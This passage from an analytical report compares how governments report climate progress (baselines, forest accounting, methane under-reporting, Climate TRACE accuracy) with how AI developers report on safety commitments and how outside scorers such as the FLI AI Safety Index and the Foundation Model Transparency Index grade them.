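The gap between projected warming under pledges and under current policies can also shrink without any improvement in policy. The abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C under the pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. A year later, the projection for current policies was the same, but the one for pledges had risen to 2.6°C. Small changes like these need some caution because methods change too. In 2025, Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook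 now for four years* attributed a 0.1°C drop in its policy projection largely to a change in method. That drop is as large as Climate Action Tracker's entire implementation gap for 2026.

The size of the gap also depends on which promises count. Many countries have promised to reach net zero emissions by around mid-century. When Climate Action Tracker adds binding long-term targets, projected warming falls to 2.1°C and the implementation gap grows to 0.6°C. Governments have promised much more for the distant future than for the next decade, and current policies fall far short of those long-term promises.

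An implementation gap can exist because a government hasn't adopted enough policies or because the policies it adopted don't work. A list of policies may help readers spot the first problem, but they also need information about the policies' effects to spot the second. Stechemesser and colleagues calculated that if all 41 countries matched past successes, with one average-sized fall in emissions in each sector before 2030, this would close only 26 per cent of the 23-billion-tonne emissions gap that UNEP's 2022 report estimated for 2030.

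### What to look for besides adoption

Someone reading a list of policies could make a better guess about results by looking at how strict the policies are, how they fit together and whether anyone enforces them.

A count of laws largely misses their **strictness**, which researchers call stringency. For a carbon tax, this could be the price per tonne, and for a building code, the amount of heat that a wall may lose. In the database that Eskander and Fankhauser used, an amended law replaces the earlier version, so a government that doubles its carbon tax is still counted as having one law. The OECD's database also records when governments substantially tighten a policy.

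OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) gives low prices as one reason why carbon pricing has not consistently cut electricity emissions in developing countries. Stechemesser and colleagues found no large falls linked to pricing there, although pricing made up about 13 per cent of the policies. They suggest another reason, that many of these countries lack competitive electricity markets. A higher price might not achieve much if power companies have no reason to respond to it. Their study treats the tightening of a policy as an event, much like an adoption, so it doesn't show how much further emissions fall with each increase in strictness.

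As another alternative to counting policies, Baker et al. (2020) offer an index of policy effort for 36 countries, based on each country's mix of policies. The index is more informative than a count, but it still measures actions rather than outcomes.

Stechemesser and colleagues found that, in most cases, emissions fell more when a policy was part of a mix. In buildings, falls linked to bans and phase-outs averaged about 32 per cent with other policies and 13 per cent alone. Adding a price often seemed to help. Taxation, a category that includes emissions trading, was the exception and did about as well or better alone.

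These comparisons cover only cases in which emissions fell a lot. They don't show how many policy combinations failed, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a new one is to succeed. The researchers also can't rule out that a single policy in each combination caused most of the reduction.

Eskander and Fankhauser tested the effect of enforcement by weighting each law by the country's score for the rule of law, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a country scoring 0.9, an older law lowered emissions per unit of output by 2.43 per cent, compared with 0.27 per cent in a country scoring 0.1. This difference is ninefold because the model multiplies each law by the score. The weighted model also explained no more of the variation in the data than the main one. And the score reflects perceptions of courts, police and contracts in general, not whether anyone inspects factories or boilers. It seems very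 likely that enforcement matters, but these numbers are weak evidence of how much.

The difference between acts and executive orders is firmer evidence because the researchers estimated the two effects separately, but that difference doesn't apply everywhere. China sets much of its climate policy through executive orders, including its five-year plans, and Chinese industry had one of the large falls.

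The official table of policies has no columns for strictness, enforcement or links to other policies, but a government could include these in the description. For a building code, it could state the maximum heat loss allowed, the share of new homes that inspectors visited, the share that failed, and any heating tax or insulation grant that applies to the same homes.

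## How can a climate report overstate progress?

A climate report can overstate progress even if every number in it is correct. A government can list its policies in a way that suggests more effort than it has made, or compare its emissions with a level that makes them look low. Some governments may do this on purpose, but it can also happen because a ministry is short of staff or follows the rules. The official entries below show what the reporting format permits. They do not prove bad faith, and in several cases the country itself published the figures that reveal the problem.

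### Making a list of policies look longer

The easiest way to lengthen a list of policies is to include old ones. Suppose a country adopted its building code in 2005 and made its climate pledge in 2020. It can list the code in its first transparency report and in every later one. The entry is accurate, and the code may still be saving fuel, but the country didn't adopt it in response to the pledge. Readers can spot old policies by checking their start years.

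A government can also report one policy as several. The building code could appear as a standard for homes, a standard for offices, a training scheme for inspectors and an information campaign for builders. Splitting can also distort the estimates of emission reductions. Suppose heating a house emits 4 tonnes a year, and insulation alone would save 2 tonnes and a heat pump alone would save 3. If two ministries each report their own saving, the total is 5 tonnes, more than the heating emitted. Countries can avoid this by giving one estimate for a whole group of policies, as some did in the first reports.

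Policy counts also include plans. About a quarter of the 4,816 policies in the UNFCCC synthesis of the first reports were not yet in effect, so treating the total as the number of working policies overstates that number by about a third.

Repeals are harder to spot because countries don't have to report them. *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026) reports that President Trump announced the end of American methane regulations in October 2026. The United States no longer owes these reports because it left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but a country that ended its methane rules while still a member could delete them from its table without comment. The EU, which does have to report, was preparing to delay its own methane rules, but its entry might not change because a delayed law still counts as adopted.

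The second round of reports will give readers their first chance to compare two of these tables from the same country and look for missing entries.

### Comparing today with a forecast

Outcome reports need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect reported progress more than the emissions do. Thailand's pledge limits its 2030 emissions to 388.5 million tonnes, 30 per cent below its baseline, a forecast of 555 million for that year. In the UNFCCC compilation of indicators, Thailand reports 2022 emissions of 385.9 million tonnes, 30.46 per cent below the baseline, which would mean it met its target eight years early.

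The calculation compares emissions in 2022 with a forecast for 2030. A forecast that leaves out climate policy usually rises over time, so Thailand's forecast for 2022 was presumably below 555 million tonnes, and the true gap in 2022 was smaller than 30 per cent. The entry doesn't include the forecast for 2022, so readers can't work out how much smaller it was.

Andorra avoids this problem by comparing each year with the forecast for the same year. Its net emissions in 2021 were 42.5 per cent below that year's forecast. If it had used its forecast for 2030, as Thailand did, it could have reported 48.7 per cent.

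A higher forecast also makes a target easier to meet. If Thailand had projected 500 million tonnes for 2030, a 30 per cent cut would have meant a limit of 350 million, and its 2022 emissions would have been 10 per cent above the limit instead of just below it. A government that writes its own forecast therefore has some influence over how hard its target is. Nobody can prove the forecast wrong, because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the policies. AI developers face the same difficulty when they claim to have reduced a risk.

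The UNFCCC synthesis shows roughly how much the type of target affects the verdict. This table leaves out the 11 pledges that the secretariat could not assess.

| Type of target | Pledges assessed | Pledges showing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Below a projected baseline | 19 | 19 |
| Below a past year's emissions | 22 | 15 |
| Several targets at once | 12 | 4 (the other 8 were mixed) |
| Below a fixed level | 5 | 4 |
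| Emissions per unit of economic output | 3 | 3 |
| Total emissions budget for a period | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon neutrality, policies or side benefits | 4 | 4 |

All 19 countries with a projected baseline showed progress, compared with 15 of the 22 that use a past year. Countries in the first group only had to keep emissions below a projection that usually rises, so their result doesn't show that they have better climate policies. UNFCCC notes that such targets usually allow emissions to rise too. Missing data may also have improved the group's result, since another nine countries with projected baselines supplied too little information to be assessed, compared with one country that uses a past year.

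A poor country where millions of people still lack electricity can reasonably set this type of target and promise to increase its emissions more slowly, since requiring a cut below a past year's level might be unfair. But "30 per cent below baseline" and "30 per cent below 1990" are not similar achievements.

### Changing the starting point

A baseline set at a past year's emissions does not depend on a forecast, but it can still change because countries recalculate emissions for earlier years when they improve their inventories.

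Solomon Islands pledged to cut its emissions from their 2015 level by 14 per cent by 2025 and 33 per cent by 2030. It originally put its 2015 emissions at 779.73 thousand tonnes, but revised that figure to 519.02 thousand in its first transparency report. Its 2022 emissions were 576.83 thousand tonnes, which is 26 per cent below the old 2015 figure and 11 per cent above the new one.

With the old figure, the country would appear to have beaten its 2025 target three years early, but with the new one, it has moved away from the target and would have to cut its 2022 emissions by about 23 per cent to reach it. Only the second comparison is valid, because both of its figures come from the improved inventory. The first mixes figures from two versions of the inventory, so a change in how emissions were measured looks like a cut in emissions.

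This is why the rules call for countries to update the starting level, as appropriate, whenever they recalculate the inventory. Solomon Islands updated it and claimed no progress on emissions, entering only the code for "flexibility" in that cell.

An incomplete update can leave two starting points in the same entry. Uzbekistan promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 35 per cent between 2010 and 2030, and reports 1.69 kilograms per dollar for 2022. One row of its entry gives the 2010 level as 4.28 kilograms, using 2011 prices, and another gives a recalculated level of 2.85 kilograms, using 2015 prices. Emissions per dollar fell by 61 per cent from the first level, or by 41 per cent from the second. Uzbekistan says it now uses 2015 prices, so the smaller fall is the one to trust, though either would meet the target.

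Some legitimate revisions make a country's progress look slightly better. Tunisia's recalculation raised its 2010 starting level from 0.555 to 0.563 tonnes per thousand dinars of output, which added about one percentage point to its reduction.

### Dividing by a growing economy

Guyana pledged to become more energy-efficient, and one of its indicators is fossil energy use per unit of gross domestic product (GDP). Between 2016 and 2022, its fossil energy use rose by 8.2 per cent while its GDP grew by 221.2 per cent. The indicator therefore fell by about 66 per cent (1.082 ÷ 3.212 ≈ 0.34). Guyana reports that it is on track towards its efficiency target.

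Guyana began producing oil offshore in 2019, and exporting oil adds far more to a country's GDP than to the fuel it burns at home. The country therefore probably didn't become three times as efficient at using energy in six years. The emissions from burning the exported oil belong in the inventories of the countries that buy it. Guyana's entry separately discloses the rise in total fossil energy use.

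Whole industries can show the same pattern. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy data, estimates that methane emissions per unit of oil and gas produced have fallen by around 10 per cent since 2019. Yet total methane emissions from energy showed no sign of falling in 2025, according to the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*.

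### Counting what forests absorb

Many countries report net emissions, the tonnes they emit minus the tonnes their forests and soils absorb. Of the 79 pledges in the UNFCCC synthesis, 60 count land use in this way or include a specific target for it, such as planting trees. A lower net figure may mean that a country burned less coal or that its forests grew faster.

Bhutan, for example, has pledged to remain carbon neutral, which it defines as emitting no more than its forests absorb. It absorbed 7.0 million tonnes more than it emitted in 2021 and 6.8 million tonnes more in 2022, and it projects a margin of 6.5 million tonnes for 2030. Bhutan can truthfully report that it is on track in all three years, even though the margin is shrinking. The margin alone doesn't show whether this is because emissions are rising or because the forests are absorbing less.

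Deforestation can change quickly, so the choice of year also affects how much progress a report shows. Brazil gives net emissions of 1.82 billion tonnes for 2020, 28.8 per cent below 2005, in the cell for its most recent information. It attributes the low figure mainly to less deforestation. Its comment on progress gives 2.04 billion tonnes for 2022, 20.4 per cent below 2005. A reader who looked only at the first cell would miss the 12 per cent rise between 2020 and 2022.

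The definition of a forest can hide losses too. Guyana tracks the share of its territory covered by forest, and counts an area as deforested only if tree crown cover falls below 30 per cent and stays there. Loggers could thin a forest from 80 per cent cover to 35 per cent without affecting the indicator, even though the felled trees held carbon.

South Africa excludes natural disturbances, such as wildfires, from its target. This is reasonable because a government can't prevent every wildfire, but a country would overstate its progress if it ignored the carbon released by a fire and then counted the carbon absorbed by the new trees. South Africa lists one indicator with natural disturbances and one without, which should let readers see how much the exclusion matters. However, the compilation gives both indicators the same label and the same value, 394.3 million tonnes, in the row for the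 latest data.

A more basic difficulty is deciding which carbon absorption a government deserves credit for. Trees grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide, regardless of how they are managed. A country that counts everything its managed forests absorb will include some of this extra growth, while a scientist isolating the effect of human management will try to exclude it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has held an expert meeting on reconciling such estimates, according to *IPCC Expert Meeting on Reconciling anthropogenic land use GHG estimates* (2025), a page from the forestry research organisation CIFOR-ICRAF.

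Poor data make all of these problems worse. In the first reports, countries asked for help with land use more often than with anything else, according to *Boosting transparency of forest data*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Many understood the official guidance but lacked the tools and data to apply it.

### Methane missing from the inventories

Everything so far assumes that the emissions figures are about right. For methane from fossil fuels, they often aren't.

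Most inventories contain estimates rather than measurements. A country might estimate its methane leaks by multiplying its number of gas wells by a standard amount per well. If the wells leak twice that amount, the inventory will omit half of the methane, even though the government followed an accepted method and counted every well.

The IEA's 2025 estimate of methane from energy was about 80 per cent higher than the total countries had reported to the UNFCCC, according to a passage quoted in Nucleation Capital's *IEA's Global Methane Tracker 2025*. The gap was narrowest in Europe, where countries report regularly and some producers take measurements. Outlook Business' *Global Methane Emissions Stay High in 2025 Despite Climate Pledges, Says Report* gives the IEA's estimate that the energy sector emitted 124 million tonnes of methane in 2025. Ember, an energy think tank, finds in its *Global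 Coal Mine Methane Review 2026* (2026) that countries report only a fraction of the methane from their coal mines. The UN considers that nobody properly measures the methane from more than half of the world's oil and gas production, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Méi schiedlech wéi Kuelendioxid* (2026).

The gap looks much smaller when farms and landfills are included. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and non-profits that publishes its own emissions estimates, puts the UNFCCC total for methane from all human sources at 326 million tonnes, compared with 345 million in the IEA's inventory. The difference is 19 million tonnes, but an 80 per cent gap in energy alone would be more than 50 million. The two comparisons may cover different years or countries, or the official figures for farming and waste may be higher than the independent ones. There is strong evidence that countries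 under-report methane from fossil fuels, but the size of the total methane gap is less clear.

Better measurement can make a country's progress look worse. If a government starts to measure leaks from its wells and finds twice as much methane as the standard figure it had been using, its reported emissions will jump that year unless it also recalculates earlier years. Reconstructing what the wells leaked in 2005 may be hard, so some governments may prefer to keep the standard figure.

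Pledges to cut methane have grown much faster than results. Health Policy Watch's *Methane emissions from fossil fuels near record highs* reports that company pledges to bring methane emissions close to zero now cover more than half of the world's oil and gas output, up from less than 20 per cent in 2021, but that the IEA found a "large implementation gap".

### What satellites and Climate TRACE can check

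More than 25 satellites that can help find methane leaks were in orbit by 2025, according to the IEA's *Methane data and transparency continue to improve*, and they can spot a major leak within days. They can also test national methane totals. *An audit from orbit* (2026), from Harvard University's Salata Institute, reports satellite evidence that some countries miscount their methane.

But only 13 per cent of satellite methane alerts lead to any response from the government or company responsible, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026). The UN Environment Programme wants countries to investigate and fix 80 per cent of major leaks by 2030, a level that only ten countries have reached.

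Small, scattered sources are much harder to see. Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* that dairy farms and rice fields can fall below a satellite's detection limit. Researchers can also estimate a whole region's emissions by working backwards from the gas in the atmosphere, but this usually gives a net total and doesn't show which farms or factories the gas came from.

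Climate TRACE tries to fill these gaps by combining satellite images with other data. It publishes monthly estimates about two months after the emissions occur, while official inventories can be two or three years old. Its estimates for individual facilities cover 74 per cent of global emissions. It also covers countries that rarely report. According to Lancellotti and colleagues, who built the database, Iran and Algeria last reported to the UNFCCC in 2000, and Qatar in 2007.

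For most sources, Climate TRACE calculates emissions and doesn't observe them. In simplified form, the method is:

activity = capacity × share of capacity in use

emissions = activity × emissions per unit of activity

A power station's capacity is the most electricity it could generate. A satellite image might show steam from the cooling towers, which helps a computer model estimate how much of that capacity the plant is using. Where no such estimate exists, Climate TRACE may use an average. Suppose a country has two identical plants, one running at 90 per cent of capacity and the other at 10 per cent. An analyst who assumes 50 per cent for both will get the correct national total but the wrong figure for each plant.

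This seems to have happened in the United States. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (2024), by Kevin Gurney's group at Northern Arizona University, examined 1,726 American plants for which Climate TRACE had not used AI. Only 8.7 per cent of Climate TRACE's estimates were within 20 per cent of those in Vulcan, the group's own database, mainly because Climate TRACE had applied a national average running rate. Lancellotti and colleagues report an average error of 1.25 million tonnes across 7,163 power plants, in a dataset where estimates range from zero to 35 million tonnes. An error of that size would be minor for the largest plants but could exceed a small plant's entire emissions.

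The same group then compared Climate TRACE's figures for road traffic emissions with Vulcan's in 260 American urban areas. *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026) reports an average difference of 70.4 per cent, with Climate TRACE lower. The paper seems to measure the difference against the average of the two databases, which would make Climate TRACE's figures about half of Vulcan's. An earlier version of the Climate TRACE data was far too high by the same standard.

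Climate TRACE co-founder Gavin McCormick disputes the finding. He says in Gizmodo's *This AI-Powered Carbon Emissions Database Has an Embarrassing Error, Study Claims* that Climate TRACE's total for American road transport in 2021 was 1.5 billion tonnes, close to the official 1.45 billion. Gurney also has a stake in the comparison because his laboratory produced Vulcan. Vulcan itself has an uncertainty of about 14 per cent.

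But the matching totals are weaker evidence than they seem. According to Gurney and colleagues, Climate TRACE multiplied its traffic predictions by 0.3255 to make them consistent with national totals in EDGAR, another emissions database. EDGAR depends partly on energy statistics that countries report themselves. Lancellotti and colleagues reviewed 20 global datasets and found that all used some self-reported data. If a country misreports how much fuel it burns, the same error may appear in the database used to check its report.

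Independent data are therefore most useful for large methane leaks, for countries that don't report, and for facilities whose owners disclose suspiciously little. Lancellotti and colleagues mention several companies for which Climate TRACE's estimates were more than three times the disclosed emissions. Even perfect measurements couldn't settle whether Thailand's forecast for 2030 was too high, or whether it makes sense for Guyana to divide its emissions by GDP, because those are choices about what to compare emissions with.

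### How good were the first reports?

*Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) scores countries' reports on data and governance. It covers the 105 countries, including the EU's members, that had submitted reports by late February 2025. Its CIFOR-ICRAF summary, *Are countries delivering on transparency?*, rates the accuracy of data reporting as generally high but finds limited information on governance. Richer countries were much more likely to submit early, so the missing reports might have scored lower.

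A report can score high for accuracy and still understate methane emissions, because the researchers scored the reports and did not measure leaks. For example, a country can describe its methods well but use a standard leakage figure that is too low. Pingault and Martius recommend better input data, more advanced estimation methods and less reliance on flexibility.

The official reviewers could catch some of these problems, such as a starting level that a country forgot to update, but there aren't enough reviewers. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries’ First Biennial Transparency Reports Review*, which examined 23 reports, found shortages of money and trained reviewers. In May 2026, the UNFCCC secretariat tried reviewing reports from several of Africa's least developed countries together in Kigali, which reduced costs.

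Many developing countries rely heavily on international consultants, partly because there are no standard indicators for tracking a pledge, according to submissions and reports that UNFCCC summarised in June 2026. If a consultant leaves after the first report, the next team may not know how to recalculate the baseline and could publish a misleading comparison without noticing.

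## What do AI developers report, and what have outside scorers found?

AI developers mostly report which safeguards they have, which tests they run and, less often, what the tests found. None of the seven main commitments and laws requires a developer to show that risk has fallen from a stated baseline. Outside scorers have found that many companies don't even document the actions they promised. But a company can score low because it did little or just published little.

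### What the commitments and laws require

The table sorts the requirements by type. Its information on the three American state laws comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Commitment or law | What developers report | Type of report | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Red-teaming, security, rewards for finding flaws, watermarks; results of safety tests | Safeguards, evaluation results | Nobody |
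| Seoul commitments (2024) | A safety framework with risk thresholds; models' capabilities and limitations | Mostly safeguards | The company, which decides how outsiders take part |
| Hiroshima reporting framework (2025, revised 2026) | Answers to questions about risk management, security and other practices | Mostly safeguards | The OECD publishes and analyses the answers |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | A safety framework; for the most advanced models, evaluation results and reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | Safeguards, evaluation results, risk estimates | The EU's AI Office |
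| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; serious incidents within 15 days | Safeguards, evaluation results, incidents | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | Safeguards, incidents | State authorities, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
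| Illinois's SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Similar to the other two states | Safeguards, incidents | State authorities, plus independent auditors every year from 2028 |

Under the Seoul text, as reproduced in AGORA, companies should consider how well their safeguards work when they assess a model's risks, and an assessor should be able to tell whether a model has breached a threshold. But a company may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It should still share those details with trusted outsiders, such as its home government, so it could keep its commitments even if the public sees little of the evidence.

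The Hiroshima framework has a standard questionnaire, which makes it the AI arrangement most like the Paris Agreement's common tables. It grew out of a process that Japan started during its 2023 G7 presidency. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes structured questions based on the 11 actions in a voluntary code of conduct, and counts 25 reports in the first round. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the original questionnaire covered seven areas, including risk identification, information security, governance and safety research, which are mostly things that companies do. The OECD launched version 2.0 in 2026, describing it as streamlined and easier for smaller companies to use. It also invites companies to update their reports every year.

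The EU code and the state laws go further. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs has to explain to the AI Office why the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable. That explanation concerns the level of risk rather than how far it has fallen, so it isn't quite demonstrated risk reduction. The incident reports under the state laws are the closest thing to outcome data in the table.

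### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on a set of AI commitments, and it covers the oldest set. It scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the White House's own wording of the eight commitments. A company got a point for an indicator if its publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

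Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so individual scores involve a fair amount of judgment. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. A promise to "protect children", for example, seems hard to score without making some choices.

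The mean score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 per cent). Apple earned its points for joining a government-run consortium, describing its models' capabilities, doing safety research and working on privacy. It had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it.

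The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41 per cent. Membership helped with two of the information-sharing indicators, but two points out of 30 are less than 7 percentage points, which could explain at most about a fifth of the gap.

Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, because it reports two different scores for Palantir, a data analysis company. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, which produces the lower average, but the charts show it with all three points, which produces the higher one. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

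### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues make clear that a zero means they did not find enough public evidence, not that the company did nothing. They also point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

This matters most for weight security. Describing defences in detail may help attackers, so a company could score zero through carelessness or sensible secrecy. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much danger. That seems right for a basic statement such as "only staff who need the weights can access them", but less convincing for the details an outsider would need to judge how good the security is.

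A partial disclosure can also score zero. Adobe tested its image generator Firefly internally, but the researchers couldn't tell which risks the tests covered, so they gave it no point for internal red-teaming.

Some points are equally uninformative. Anthropic got all four points for watermarking because it made no models that produce audio or images. Without those four indicators, its score would fall from 80 to 77 per cent. The average for watermarking was 92 per cent across all 16 companies, but 84 per cent for the eight that made such models.

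### Thirty indicators, none about harm

| Commitment | Indicators | What earns a point | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Testing internally, testing with outsiders, covering every listed risk | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | Sharing with companies and governments, joining a forum, sharing risks through a forum | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | Secure storage, a programme against insider threats, limited access | 17% or 23% |
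| Third-party reporting | 2 | Offering rewards for finding flaws, including AI in existing reward schemes | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | Marking audio, marking images, providing detection tools, working on standards | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | Publishing capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial tests | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | Empowering safety teams, safety research, privacy, child protection | 55% |
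| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | Supporting research, training and public understanding | 35% |

Twenty-three of the indicators concern actions, and the seven under public reporting concern disclosures. None measures whether harm or risk fell, because the researchers were scoring what the companies had promised, and the companies hadn't promised to reduce either.

Wang and colleagues gave points for steps taken, even on the few indicators that sound like outcomes. "Protect children", for example, could mean that fewer children come to harm, but Meta got the point for working with two child protection organisations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They decided to credit helpful steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against the goal, whereas an outcome indicator would have had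 to reflect both.

Companies scored low on the two indicators closest to evaluation results. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five published safety evaluations and only five published the results of adversarial tests. Amazon, for example, reported using several kinds of red-teaming but not what the red teams found. A company could get both points even if its results were worrying, because the points are for publishing.

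The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that had offered rewards for finding flaws since before 2023 could get the same point as one that started because of its promise. Climate reports have the same problem when a country lists a building code that is older than its pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did for each part of it and how that differs from what they would have done anyway. They also want commitments to be more precise and to fit the company, since it makes little sense to ask a business that hardly develops models to protect model weights.

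Companies sometimes rated themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta counted its public releases as information sharing, but the researchers required information beyond what was already public. Salesforce credited itself for a scheme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, but didn't specify that the scheme covered AI systems. Anthropic had a page listing the actions it had taken on each of its commitments. The researchers recommend this page as a model for other companies, though it is still Anthropic's own account.

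### Tracking the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they gave each company until the AI summit in France in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of this promise.

A company could meet every part of the promise without a good framework. The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and gave six companies an F. It found that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete throughout the industry. The grades are one advocacy group's opinion, but later reviews by others made the same complaint about thresholds.

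More companies published frameworks after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists ten of the original 16 as having published one. The ten do not include IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, or Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices. A tracker with looser criteria might have counted both, for a total of 12.

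A tracker that only records whether each company has a safety framework also misses later changes to it, just as a count of a country's climate policies stays the same when the government weakens one. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios covered this retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

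### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best. FLI averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the area scores to get an overall score on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

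| Company | Score | Grade | Published a safety framework | Answered FLI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

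OpenAI has a C in the index's main table but a C+ in the text, probably because its score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

Two of the companies without a framework, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had promised at Seoul to publish one and were almost 16 months late when FLI stopped collecting evidence. FLI says it gave companies without frameworks slightly higher scores if they had signed safety commitments. It is odd to credit a company for promising a framework it hasn't published, though Mistral still got an F in that area.

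About 32 of the 37 indicators concern what a company does, plans or publishes. Four are results on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Only one, which FLI added in this edition, covers actual harm. It records serious incidents involving a company's products and how the company responded.

These five indicators all belong to FLI's current harms area, which it says covers "demonstrated safety outcomes", although "evaluation results" would be a better description of the benchmarks. FLI accepts that this area probably understates real harm, and one of its reviewers called it "not a fully representative assessment".

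Reported incidents still affected the reviewers' assessments. xAI got an F for current harms, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of children on a large scale. One reviewer counted a $375 million jury finding over children's safety against Meta. Wang and colleagues had given Meta the point for protecting children, using evidence from before 2025. Both judgments can be correct, since a company can fund child protection and also run products that harm children, but a reader who saw only the list of actions would get the wrong impression.

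In risk assessment, reviewers looked for two kinds of evidence much stronger than a company's own description of its tests. They found that no company had tested the flagship model FLI assessed in a human uplift trial, which measures whether people can do more damage with a model's help. They also found that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

The index is limited because FLI relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. FLI admits that it can't easily separate poor transparency from poor safety. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't work out how much any one disclosure affected a company's grade. FLI also campaigns on AI risk, and a different panel might have graded less severely, particularly on existential safety,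 where no company got more than a D+.

### A score for transparency alone

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about the large general-purpose models they build, not on safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Two members of the team also worked on the White House study, which borrowed the index's method.

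The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 58 the year before, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025. They also scored a different set of companies. But some of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, published the energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

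Thirty-four of this index's 100 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power, energy and water. IBM was very open about these and many other things, which is reflected in its score. But it scored 53 per cent on the White House commitments, and METR doesn't list it as having a framework for severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the FLI index but are in the middle group on this one. These results are compatible because the assessments measure different things. Someone choosing a supplier might care about where the training data came from, while someone worried about biological weapons would care more about thresholds and tests.

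One of the 100 indicators comes closer to measuring risk reduction than anything in the White House study. A developer gets the point if it evaluates and discloses the impact of the safeguards it added after the main training. The developer measures that impact itself and gets the point even if the impact is small. Another indicator covers whether outsiders have the code and prompts to repeat the evaluation.

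### Raising a score by publishing more

The case for scoring disclosures is that outsiders can see little besides what a company publishes. University researchers can't inspect its servers or sit in on its release meetings. Using published material lets them apply the same rules to every company and lets others check their work. Wang and colleagues add that using only companies' own publications is fairer, because companies "control their scores" by deciding what to publish.

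Disclosure also has some value of its own, because once a company has put a claim in writing, employees, journalists and courts can compare it with what the company does. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* states that it measures transparency in order to increase it.

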